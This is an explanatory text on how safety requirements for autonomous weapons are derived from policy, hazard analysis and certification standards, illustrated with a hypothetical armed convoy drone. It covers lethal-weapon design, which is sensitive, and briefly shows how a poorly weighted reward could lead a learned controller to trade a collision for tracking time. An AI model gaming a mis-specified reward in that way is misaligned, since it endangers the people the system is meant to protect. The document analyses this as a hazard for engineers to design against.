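# Where safety specifications for autonomous weapons come from

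## What a safety specification is and where one can come from

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces that buy such weapons, or weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work, want to know beforehand that they will behave safely. Engineers can tell them only if somebody has first written a safety specification, a statement of what a system must always or never do that is precise enough to check. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that most methods of checking a machine, from mathematical proof to trials of the finished product, depend on having one.

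Safety specifications are rarely ready-made. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "specification bottleneck". The requirements for a self-driving car or a drone are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and expert knowledge, and few of them are in a form that software could test. Autonomous weapons have the same problem, and their requirements also come from the orders that govern the use of force.

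### An armed drone and three rules

Suppose an army sends twelve supply trucks along a road through farmland with an armed drone overhead. The drone carries a daylight camera, an infrared camera, a laser rangefinder and a satellite-navigation receiver, and a radio link connects it to the convoy's commander. Each truck has a beacon that sends its position to the drone once a second. Soldiers who leave the trucks and farmers in the fields carry no beacons, so the drone can find them only with its cameras. A neural network, a program that has learned its task from examples, labels what the cameras see as a truck, another vehicle, an armed person or an unarmed person, and a second network steers the drone.

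The drone may fly anywhere within three kilometres of the road, follow a person or vehicle with its cameras, warn the commander, fire either of its two small guided missiles, and break off an attack. Once the commander has authorised force, the drone itself picks the target and the moment. The commander wants it to stop attackers without harming the convoy's own side or civilians, and lays down three rules:

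1. The drone shall not damage friendly forces.
2. The drone shall not attack civilians.
3. The drone shall not fire until the commander has authorised force.

A drone that never leaves its hangar follows all three rules. Farrell and colleagues use the term passive safety for a system that stays safe as long as it does nothing. But an escort that does nothing leaves the trucks open to attack, so the rules have to work for a machine that acts.

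### From a goal to a test

The commander's wish is a goal, which names an outcome but doesn't specify how anyone would tell whether the drone had achieved it. A requirement is narrower. It is a "shall" statement in ordinary language that engineers build to and test against. The three rules are worded as requirements, but nobody could yet test the first, because it doesn't specify who counts as friendly, what counts as damage or how the drone is to determine either.

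A simpler example shows the remaining steps. The requirement might be that the drone must stay at least 30 metres from every truck while airborne. A formal property restates this for every flight the drone could make, in a logic with exact meaning, so that software can evaluate it. A test checks only one flight, for example by flying the drone over moving trucks in a gusty wind, recording the distances, and seeing whether any falls below 30 metres.

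Most problems arise in turning a goal into a requirement. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of systems engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects in its workspace while it grasps a tool. If they write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", the requirements contradict each other. If they forbid contact only with the objects on a list, they leave a loophole, since no list can include everything that might turn up. Or they may drop the detail as untestable and keep only a statement too general to guide the designer. Rule 1 of the convoy escort could go wrong in any of these ways.

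### Always, eventually, until

For machines that act over time, engineers often write formal properties in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds at which moments. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 as a way to specify computer programs. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". "Always", written □, means that a statement holds at every moment from now on. "Eventually", written ◇, means that it holds at some moment, now or later. The distance requirement becomes:

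□ (airborne → dist(drone, truck) ≥ 30)

Read aloud, the specification is "Always, if the drone is airborne, its distance from the truck is at least thirty metres." Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, write collision avoidance for vehicles in much the same form.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) defines "p until q", written p U q, as true when q comes true at some moment and p holds at every moment before it. Rule 3, no firing until authorised, sounds clear in English, but writing it with U creates two faults that appear only when someone works through the definition. First, the formula requires that authorisation arrive eventually, so it is false if the commander never authorises force, even if the drone never fires. Second, it places no limit on the drone after the first authorisation, even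 if the commander has since withdrawn it. A formula with "always" fits the intention better: always, if the drone fires, an authorisation is in force at that moment.

Computer scientists divide properties of this kind into safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens). *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) contains a liveness requirement for an experimental NASA rover, which must keep moving once on its designated path and complete the segment by reaching a traffic cone. Testers can refute the drone's distance property with a single recording of it coming as close as 25 metres, but no recording, however long, can refute a bare "eventually", because the rover might still reach the cone later. Logics with clocks solve this problem by adding a deadline, so that "eventually" becomes "within ten minutes". Sogokon and colleagues add that industry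 uses the word "safety" more loosely than computer scientists do, and that safety-critical requirements in practice often include deadlines and targets that a system must reach.

### Verification and validation

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification compares the real system's behaviour with the specification, while validation checks whether the specification captures what the system's stakeholders want. The Department of Defense defines verification in nearly the same way, but its validation checks whether the system itself meets the sponsor's operational need in the most realistic setting testers can arrange. Under either definition, a system can pass verification and fail validation. For example, a drone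 hovering a hundred metres directly above a truck satisfies the distance formula but would land on the truck if its motor failed.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, who work on verification themselves, acknowledge that it can show a system is correct only relative to the properties somebody has chosen. A proof also applies to a mathematical model of the system, which may not match the machine. They also show that well-made rules can conflict. One Singapore driving handbook advises leaving a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids crossing a solid double white line. A self-driving car that meets a badly parked vehicle beside such a line may have to break one of these rules. Verification can reveal the conflict, but somebody with authority has to decide which rule takes priority.

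The designers of the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system made that kind of decision in advance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives their priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and, last, prevent collisions, which is the system's purpose. The three convoy rules cannot conflict with one another in this way, because holding fire satisfies all of them. They conflict with the goal when the only shot that would stop an attacker might also hit a truck.

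### Why learned systems make the question harder

For conventional software, designers first specify what the program should do, then programmers write it and testers check the program against the specification. Even without a detailed design, some expectations are obvious, such as that a program should finish its work and not freeze. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes from 2026, contrasts this with neural networks, for which it may be unclear what correctness means.

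This is because machine learning developers choose a large set of examples and a training objective, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs score well. Kroll and Berzins conclude that the specification of such a system is implicit in the data and the objective. "What does one validate or verify against?" they ask. Nobody working on the convoy drone wrote a definition of "armed person" in terms of pixels. The definition comes from what the people who labelled the training images understood the term to mean, and from what the network learned from their labels.

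A reward can also hide a specification. Suppose the developers trained the steering network by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect the highest score. They gave it one point for each second it kept an attacker in view and took away 100 points for striking a truck. Two minutes of tracking would then outweigh a collision. Under this scoring, a truck is worth 100 seconds of tracking, although no one decided that it should be. Such a penalty is a soft constraint, which a system can trade against success in its mission. A hard constraint, such as "never strike a truck", does not allow that trade.

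Some kinds of AI raise the problem more than others. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI that follows human-written rules as "just software", open to standard testing. Kroll and Berzins are more cautious, because the behaviour of a rule-based expert system also emerges from how many rules combine, and nobody has stated that behaviour explicitly. Both sources regard machine learning as a challenge to traditional practice. A vision network may have hundreds of millions of parameters with no plain meaning, and a small change in its input can change its output, so testers cannot try every input or safely generalise from the ones they did try.

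What engineers can do is write properties for a network after the fact. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, did so for an airborne wildfire detector from the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems. They began with a plain expectation: if a fire looks stronger, the detector should not become less confident. To make this exact they took real infrared background images, added an artificial fire signal, and multiplied its strength by a factor α. The full property would compare every pair of strengths. The version they gave to the checking software compares each strength only with the starting one:

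f(α) ≥ f(1) for every α from 1 up to a fixed maximum

Here f(α) is the detector's confidence at strength α. The software answered each such query in under five minutes. But the simpler check misses some violations of the original expectation. A detector passes it even if its confidence rises steeply and then falls, as long as the confidence never drops below its starting value. Each answer also holds only for one background and one fire pattern.

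Another approach, runtime assurance, leaves the network unchanged and limits what it may do. A simpler, verified component monitors a complex controller as it operates and overrides commands that would break a safety rule, which someone still has to supply. The controller may be a neural network or a human pilot, as in the F-16's ground-collision system.

### Five sources

Policy is the most formal source of safety specifications. Governments and defence ministries issue it to bind their own organisations, and it changes over years. For example, the US Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012 and revised it in 2023. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approved, sets procedures under that directive's authority for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's guidebooks carry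 less weight because they only advise testers. Policy seldom sets limits in metres and seconds, so a weapons programme's safety engineers supplement it with hazard analysis, a structured search for ways the system could cause harm. The findings bind the builder once the programme adopts them as requirements, and the engineers have to reopen the analysis whenever the design changes.

Certification standards come from professional bodies, aviation authorities and the armed forces. A standard is voluntary until an authority makes it a condition of approval, and revisions take years. In 2017, ASTM International, a standards organisation, published its practice for keeping unmanned aircraft within safe flight bounds, and it revised the practice in 2021.

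Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority on when, where and how its units may use force. They bind everyone under that command and can change between missions or during one, so a formula that an engineer derived from last month's rules may be out of date before the drone takes off.

Expert knowledge is indispensable to a safety specification, but it binds no one until somebody with authority adopts it. Human operators spend years learning to avoid danger, and the Department of Defense describes transferring that knowledge into an autonomous design as a massive undertaking. Operating plans leave many assumptions unstated because planners can trust people to fill them in. Experts also disagree with one another and revise their views with experience.

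Test results come from developers and test teams. They are evidence and have no authority of their own, and any update to the software or the training data can make them out of date. But they provide numbers that no policy contains, such as the distance at which a camera begins to confuse a soldier with a farmer. Zheng and colleagues caution that a threshold estimated this way is not a guarantee.

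A single formula can draw on several of these sources. A second property Refaeli and colleagues wrote for the wildfire detector requires the confidence score to stay above a threshold for every fire within a range of strengths. They set the threshold to satisfy an operational limit on false alarms, took the weakest fire in the range from simulated trials, and got a model of blur from the sensor's manufacturer. If the customer tightens the limit on false alarms, or a new sensor blurs differently, engineers have to know which number to change. They therefore need traceability, a recorded link from each formula or test to the source that justifies it.

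## Requirements from weapons policy and hazard analysis

If the U.S. Army buys the convoy drone, the drone's engineers have to start from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. The convoy drone counts as autonomous. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed aircraft.

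### What the directive demands

Five of the directive's demands bear on how a weapon behaves. None is ready to test, and for the convoy drone each would need further decisions:

| Demand in the directive | What a tester would still need |
|---|---|
| Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ..." | A list of the decisions the commander must make, with the information and time each one needs |
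| The weapon completes engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions | A boundary and a time limit |
| If it cannot, it ends the engagement or gets more input from an operator | How the drone recognises that it cannot comply, and how fast it must stop |
| It works as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt | A set of enemy countermeasures to try, and a pass mark |
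| It is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures | An acceptable rate of unintended engagements |

The limits of time and area come closest to a test. Suppose the commander authorises force for twenty minutes against targets within 800 metres of the road. Engineers can write most of that directly as a formal property:

□ (launch → minutes since authorisation ≤ 20 and dist(target, road) ≤ 800)

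The numbers will differ from mission to mission, so the lasting requirement is that the drone accept and obey whatever limits the commander sets. The formula also omits the missile's flight time. The directive requires the weapon to *complete* engagements within the limits, and a missile launched in the last second of the twentieth minute lands in the twenty-first, so the drone would have to subtract the flight time from the time limit.

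Of these requirements, human judgment is the furthest from something an engineer could test. The phrase "has lacked a clear definition", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, as reading the phrase to mean that people must decide how, when, where and why to employ the weapon but need not control it by hand. A commander who studies the road, sends up the drone and never touches the controls again could satisfy this. Yet a defence official told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which needs no further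 intervention by an operator after activation. An engineer who worked from the official's statement might require the commander to confirm every shot, but one who worked from the directive would not.

Testers can at least measure the conditions operators need to exercise judgment. The directive requires controls that trained operators readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A test team could put twenty trained operators in front of the drone's display, start an attack on the wrong vehicle, and count how many stop it in time. A good score would show that operators can intervene, but not that they understood the situation well enough to know when they should.

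The demand about adversaries is hard to test for a different reason: an adversary who adapts will look for whatever the testers left out. Testers can still jam the drone's radio, feed it false satellite signals or park decoys beside the road, and set a pass mark for each trial.

The fifth demand depends on two definitions in the directive's glossary. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. Minimising failures means reducing the probability and consequences of such engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department adds that this does not mean never engaging targets, so keeping a drone grounded would not satisfy the demand. The directive gives no number, so somebody has to decide what level is acceptable. Testers also need to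 record the intended targets before each trial so that they can compare the drone's choice with them.

The directive names officials who must turn its language into firmer requirements, but it oddly separates the AI parts of a weapon from the rest. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts that are not AI. For the AI parts, the same official works with the department's chief digital and AI officer on testable requirements that implement the department's ethical principles for AI. One of these principles is that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The requirements for the convoy drone's vision network, the component most likely to mistake a farmer for an attacker, therefore start from principles and not from an engineering description of its task.

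### Senior approval and legal review

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The directive exempts some defensive weapons, including operator-supervised ones that protect crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage only equipment, not people. The escort drone protects crewed trucks, but it may also fire at armed attackers, so it would need both approvals.

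At the first approval, the officials check the design and test plans, including whether the way the weapon selects and engages targets accounts for risks to non-targets. Before fielding, they look for demonstrated results, and testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Later changes require further tests to confirm that critical safety features still work, and a substantially different algorithm, target set or operating environment can require a new approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

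Each approval also depends on a legal weapons review, in which lawyers examine whether a weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of armed conflict. The department requires a preliminary review before formal development and a complete one before fielding. Many other states have a similar duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When they develop or acquire a new weapon, they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. Its lawyers ask whether the weapon is of a kind that causes needless suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether any specific rule bans it.

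For the convoy drone, the question about discrimination is the most useful to engineers because the answer depends on where the drone operates. A network that reliably tells armed from unarmed people on an open road may fail in a crowded market. If the lawyers find the drone lawful only on open roads, engineers can turn that condition into a requirement that the drone shall not launch at a person inside a town's mapped boundary. The preliminary review comes early enough to influence the design, although the lawyers may have little test data then.

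A legal review cannot settle every attack in advance, because the commander has to judge from the facts of each strike whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The directive requires another review for a "modification", but it does not specify whether retraining a learning system's vision network on a month of new images counts.

### The ordered revision

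On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. "Department of War" is now a secondary name for the Department of Defense (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The department appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to work from, and any changes to testing are unknown. Members of Congress may know more, because a law for fiscal year 2024 entitles the defence committees to a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, as Basumallik and colleagues point out.

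The memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive adopts that definition, testers will have to examine the drone beyond its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it has been shown to behave acceptably. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI, at suitable levels of classification, so outsiders may never see some of them.

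The definitions may change too. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the existing ones need an update. CSIS, a Washington research institute, goes further in *Defining Autonomy*, proposing to treat the AI "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring software under the directive even when it has no direct connection to a missile. CSIS also notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Engineers who trace a requirement to one of its paragraphs will now have to check every year whether the wording has changed.

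Congress has been working on its own rules. Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether a hurried rewrite would raise the risk of friendly fire, and several other senators introduced bills. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill with a framework for autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define what that means. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon must record its target-selection data and logic. Testers can check for these records much more easily than for judgment. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show engineers what to guard against. But it repeats the directive's demand for performance against adaptive adversaries, and it makes a testing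 office responsible for ensuring this after the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, contains a rule that engineers could nearly code as written. If an unmanned weapon's communications are degraded or lost, it must not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. For the convoy drone this becomes:

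□ (link degraded and engage(x) → an operator has already selected x)

The rule still needs a definition of "degraded", which might be the loss of a certain share of messages over ten seconds. The rule would also prevent the convoy's drone from picking out an attacker by itself when a hill blocks the radio, which is what the commander wanted it to do.

These texts were proposals that negotiators could keep, change or drop. The 8 December text of the compromise defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. Earlier laws are already in force, including one from fiscal year 2026 that, according to Basumallik and colleagues, requires the department to notify Congress, with reasons, within 30 days of waiving the directive.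 AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that the same section added legal reviews to what the law covers on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

### Scoring hazards by severity and software control

The directive requires engineers to minimise failures, but they must work out for themselves which failures a particular weapon could have. For that it refers them to MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's 2012 system safety standard. Engineers who follow the standard identify hazards, score each one, reduce the risk and get a named official to accept whatever risk is left.

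The score combines severity and probability. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, and any hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic. Probability runs from improbable to frequent, with a separate category for hazards the designers have eliminated. Suppose a fault could launch a missile while soldiers are loading the drone, and engineers judge this unlikely but possible during the drone's life. Under the standard, that probability is "remote", and a catastrophic hazard with remote probability is a "serious" risk. The program manager can accept a medium risk, but a serious risk needs approval from the executive above that manager, and a high risk needs approval from the service's head of acquisition.

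This works for a switch or a rocket motor, because engineers have records of how often such parts fail. According to the standard, the probability that a single software function fails is hard to determine and can't be based on historical data, so engineers instead rate how much control the software has. The highest category is for software that controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of intervention in time to prevent an accident. The next is for software that leaves time for a person or an independent safety mechanism to step in. Lower categories cover software that needs another party to complete its command, or that only provides information.

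The severity of the possible harm and the software's degree of control determine how much safety work the developers must do. If a fault in the drone's launch software could kill someone and nobody could intervene, the developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Giving the commander time to stop the launch moves the software down one category of control, but the developers must still do the same amount of work because a fault could still kill someone. The amount of work falls only if the software cannot complete the launch alone.

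Part of this work achieves little for a neural network. An engineer can read every line of the code that runs the drone's vision network without learning whether it will mistake a shovel for a rifle, because that depends on millions of learned parameters. The standard also does not prescribe a single technique for finding hazards.

### Tracing an accident back to a command

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis technique, because many accidents happen even though every component works as designed. Analysts using older techniques usually look for parts that might break. In STPA, they treat safety as a control problem and identify which commands could be dangerous and why a controller might give them. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation.

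Leveson and John Thomas set out the method in their *STPA Handbook* of 2018. Analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft. They then look for hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions around it. An aircraft inside a thunderstorm is a hazard in this sense, but the thunderstorm itself isn't, because designers cannot control the weather. Analysts then reverse the hazard to get a first constraint, that the aircraft must stay out of thunderstorms.

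Next, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. They take each command in turn and look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because a controller

- fails to give it when it is needed,
- gives it when it is dangerous,
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

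Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, sensor data might arrive late, or a pilot might assume that a program is in control when the program is set to leave control to the pilot. Each scenario leads to a more specific constraint on the design, and no step in the analysis requires a probability.

### Have Leash: a neural-network wingman

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Kerianne Hobbs, Benjamin Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a neural network in Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test. In the test, an aircraft standing in for an unmanned wingman flies in formation with a human-piloted lead. The network, trained by reinforcement learning, steers the wingman, while a runtime-assurance component prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map.

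Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues first identified accidents, hazards and safety constraints, and drew a control structure made up of the ground station, the flight lead and the wingman. They then examined the commands passed between these three and among the wingman's components. For each unsafe control action, they looked for scenarios that could cause it and wrote safety requirements to reduce the risk. They describe the work as the first use of STPA on a neural-network controller with runtime assurance.

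The two jobs of the runtime-assurance component show how such an analysis gets from a loss to a constraint. An analyst repeating the exercise could begin with the death of the lead's pilot in a collision. The hazard is that the two aircraft come closer than a minimum distance. One unsafe control action is the network turning the wingman towards the lead when the gap is already small. It might do this because it trained mostly with leads that flew smoothly, and this one has just turned hard. The analyst can require the runtime-assurance component to override any command that would take the wingman inside the minimum distance, and to act while there is still time to turn away. Requiring that the network never turn the wrong way would not work, because nobody knows how to guarantee it.

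For the geofence, the loss might be the death of someone on the ground outside the test range, and the hazard is that the wingman crosses the boundary. The unsafe action is that the component orders the turn back too late, which may happen because its position estimate is 50 metres off or because a tailwind widens the turn. The constraint is that the component must order the turn while the wingman can still complete it inside the boundary, allowing for wind and position error.

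An analyst would find another hazard only by considering the two constraints together. When the lead flies close to the boundary, the only turn that avoids a collision may take the wingman across it. If the land beyond the boundary is empty, avoiding the collision will probably have to take priority over the geofence.

Have Leash was hypothetical, so no one has tested in flight whether its requirements were sufficient. An aircraft would have to meet them in addition to the airworthiness criteria that already apply to military aircraft.

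### A constraint for the convoy escort

The same steps work for the convoy's third rule, which already has a formula: always, if the drone fires, an authorisation is in force at that moment.

*Loss.* The drone kills people whom the commander did not want to attack.

*Hazard.* The drone is able to launch a missile while the commander does not want force used.

In the control structure, the commander authorises force or withdraws authorisation by radio. The drone's software stores the latest instruction and orders the launch. The drone sends video and status reports back over the same link.

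*Unsafe control actions.* If the software doesn't order a launch when attackers close in, soldiers may die. If it orders one too late, the attackers may already be among the trucks. A launch is also unsafe if the commander has already withdrawn authorisation.

In one scenario, the commander authorises a drone to use force against a pickup truck, then sees children in the back and withdraws the authorisation. A hill blocks the radio for eight seconds, so the withdrawal doesn't reach the drone in time. The drone's memory still contains "authorised", so it fires.

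Nothing in this scenario has failed. The commander acted correctly, the network correctly recognised the pickup, and the software followed its latest instruction. The weakness is in the formula, which refers to whether an authorisation is in force. The drone can't observe that directly and can only detect which messages have arrived.

One remedy is to make each authorisation expire. The commander's radio sends a confirmation every half second for as long as the authorisation stands, marked with the time of sending, and stops when the commander withdraws it. The new requirement is that the drone shall not launch unless it holds a confirmation less than two seconds old:

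□ (launch → age of latest confirmation < 2 s)

If the clocks agree, the drone can no longer launch more than two seconds after a withdrawal, whatever happens to the radio. The two-second limit is a placeholder. With a shorter limit, the people in the pickup are safer, but brief radio dropouts are more likely to disarm the escort, and an enemy with a jammer could disarm it on purpose. Tests can show how long dropouts usually last on such roads, but the commander or someone more senior has to decide which risk to accept.

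The constraint also covers only the launch. Ordering a missile already in flight to break off is a separate control action, and the analyst would have to check that order for the same four kinds of unsafe action.

### What hazard analysis misses

Analysts can find only the hazards they think to look for, and no step in STPA proves that a list is complete. If the control structure leaves out the mechanic who updates the drone's software, the analysis won't reveal what happens when half the beacons run last month's version. Leveson and Thomas reply that the method at least forces analysts to consider each of the four ways every command could be unsafe. They also report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older techniques found, and many more that involved software or happened without any failure. These results are encouraging, but people who developed or favoured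 the method carried out many of the comparisons, and finding more causes than another technique does not show how many remain.

Critics also complain that STPA produces long lists without showing which items matter most. A programme manager with a fixed budget has to choose, and MIL-STD-882E offers a ranking. Defenders of STPA answer that most probabilities for new software are made up, and that a made-up probability is worse than none. This is persuasive for design mistakes such as the stored authorisation, which will recur whenever a hill, a withdrawal and a target coincide. The argument is weaker for a vision network, because testers can measure how often the network mislabels people in given conditions. A programme can use STPA to find the hazards and MIL-STD-882E to decide who must accept the remaining risk.

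Hazard analysis is harder to apply to learned components. An analysis of the convoy drone will quickly identify the unsafe action "launches at a farmer whom the network has labelled as armed", but the matching constraint, that the network shall not mislabel farmers, only restates the goal. Hazard analysis cannot show which farmers the network will mislabel, but analysts can constrain another part of the system, as with the wingman. They might require the label to stay the same for several seconds and from more than one angle before the drone launches, or require the drone to ask the commander whenever a person carries something long and thin.

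Somebody also has to choose the losses that the analysis begins with. An army's engineers will list dead soldiers, wrecked trucks and probably dead civilians without prompting, but they may not think to include damage to an irrigation pump that a village depends on. However, the method requires them to write the list down before they design anything, so a lawyer or a commander can read it and add losses they missed.

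## Requirements from certification standards

The convoy drone is an aircraft, so an airworthiness authority has to approve it before it flies. For US military aircraft, the authority uses MIL-HDBK-516C, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, a Department of Defense handbook issued in December 2014. Its sections cover subjects such as structures, engines, system safety (section 14), and computer systems and software (section 15). A certification standard exists before the design does and records what authorities learned from earlier aircraft, whereas engineers start a hazard analysis from one design.

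### Criteria, standards and methods of compliance

The US Air Force bulletin *Development of an Airworthiness Certification Basis* (2011), which covers the handbook's previous edition, explains how such a document works by comparing it to a high jump. The criterion, which nobody may change, is that the athlete must clear the bar without knocking it off. The standard is the height of the bar, which varies by age group, just as an airworthiness standard can differ between a fighter and a tanker. The method of compliance is how officials confirm the jump, whether by measuring it, watching it, or accepting evidence of an earlier one.

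Most criteria are qualitative, along the lines of "verify that this is safe", so the standard and the method have to make them measurable. The bulletin's own example concerns electromagnetic interference:

| Part | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What must be true? | All equipment on the aircraft is electromagnetically compatible |
| Standard | How good is good enough? | Equipment that has to run at the same time can do so without endangering the flight |
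| Method of compliance | What counts as proof? | A test of the whole aircraft, with the results analysed against a military standard |

A programme's engineers go through every criterion and record whether it applies to their aircraft. They can leave out the propeller criteria for a drone without propellers, but they need an exemption to leave out a criterion because it would be hard for their design to meet. The remaining criteria, with their standards and methods, form the certification basis. For a new aircraft, the Air Force's airworthiness authority approves this basis before the government awards the contract.

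European armed forces have a parallel document, the MAWA Forum's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria (EMACC)* (2018), which follows the structure of MIL-HDBK-516C and was endorsed by a group of national military authorities. Under its criterion 14.3.3, software "shall not initiate hazardous events or mishaps", whether the power is on or off. The criterion doesn't list the hazardous events, so the programme's hazard analysis has to supply them before the criterion can serve as a safety specification for the whole drone.

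Airworthiness criteria also cover only part of what an armed drone does. Another European criterion requires that inactive weapon functions not reduce the aircraft's safety below a set threshold. The section on armament covers whether the aircraft is compatible with its guns, missiles and lasers, including whether a missile clears the airframe as it leaves. These criteria would help stop the convoy drone from crashing into a truck, but they don't cover whether the person it fires at is a farmer.

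The fourth part of a certification standard, usually left unwritten, is the rationale for its criteria. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) points out that MIL-HDBK-516C rests on an informal or unrecorded rationale for why meeting its criteria makes an aircraft airworthy. The omission does little harm while new aircraft resemble old ones. When multicore processors began to replace single-core ones, the USAF drafted new standards and methods of compliance in 2022 and needed no new criterion. Neural networks are a bigger departure, because the handbook was written on the assumption that engineers could check a controller directly. To judge whether some other kind of evidence would do as well, an engineer has to reconstruct the unwritten rationale.

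### Tracing code to requirements

The best-known standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. It is a civil standard and formally voluntary. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. A manufacturer that uses another method must show that the method gives an equivalent level of software safety.

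Developers who follow DO-178C first assign the software a level from A to E, according to how bad a failure would be. They write high-level requirements and refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to turn straight into code. Then they trace requirements to code and code back to requirements, to find functions that are missing and code that may do something nobody asked for. They also write tests from the requirements and measure which code the tests run. If no test reaches a line of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line does not belong there.

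Suppose the convoy drone must return to the road if it loses its radio link for ten seconds. One low-level requirement is to start a timer when a message arrives, another is to reset the timer at each new message, and a third is to order the return when the timer reaches ten seconds. A programmer can implement each requirement in a line or two of code, and a reviewer can trace each line to the requirement that justifies it.

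This chain is incomplete for the drone's vision network. Developers can write the high-level requirement and test the finished network against it, but they have nothing in between to trace. The network's behaviour depends on its learned parameters, and no low-level requirement explains why one of them is 0.31 and not 0.29. Measuring code coverage, which should expose untested behaviour, does not help either. The code is a short program that multiplies and adds numbers in the same way for every image, so a single test with a photograph of an empty field gives almost complete coverage.

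*Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority to everyone it regulates, concludes that AI differs from ordinary software especially in its low-level requirements and how engineers verify them. The resulting risks may be hard to quantify. Extra testing cannot fully solve this problem, because nobody can test a complex program in every foreseeable condition.

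### New standards for learned software

SAE International, based in the United States, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee's gap analysis, examined why engineers cannot reliably use existing standards for AI. The two bodies are writing a standard to fill this gap, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, which covers aircraft and ground equipment that use machine learning.

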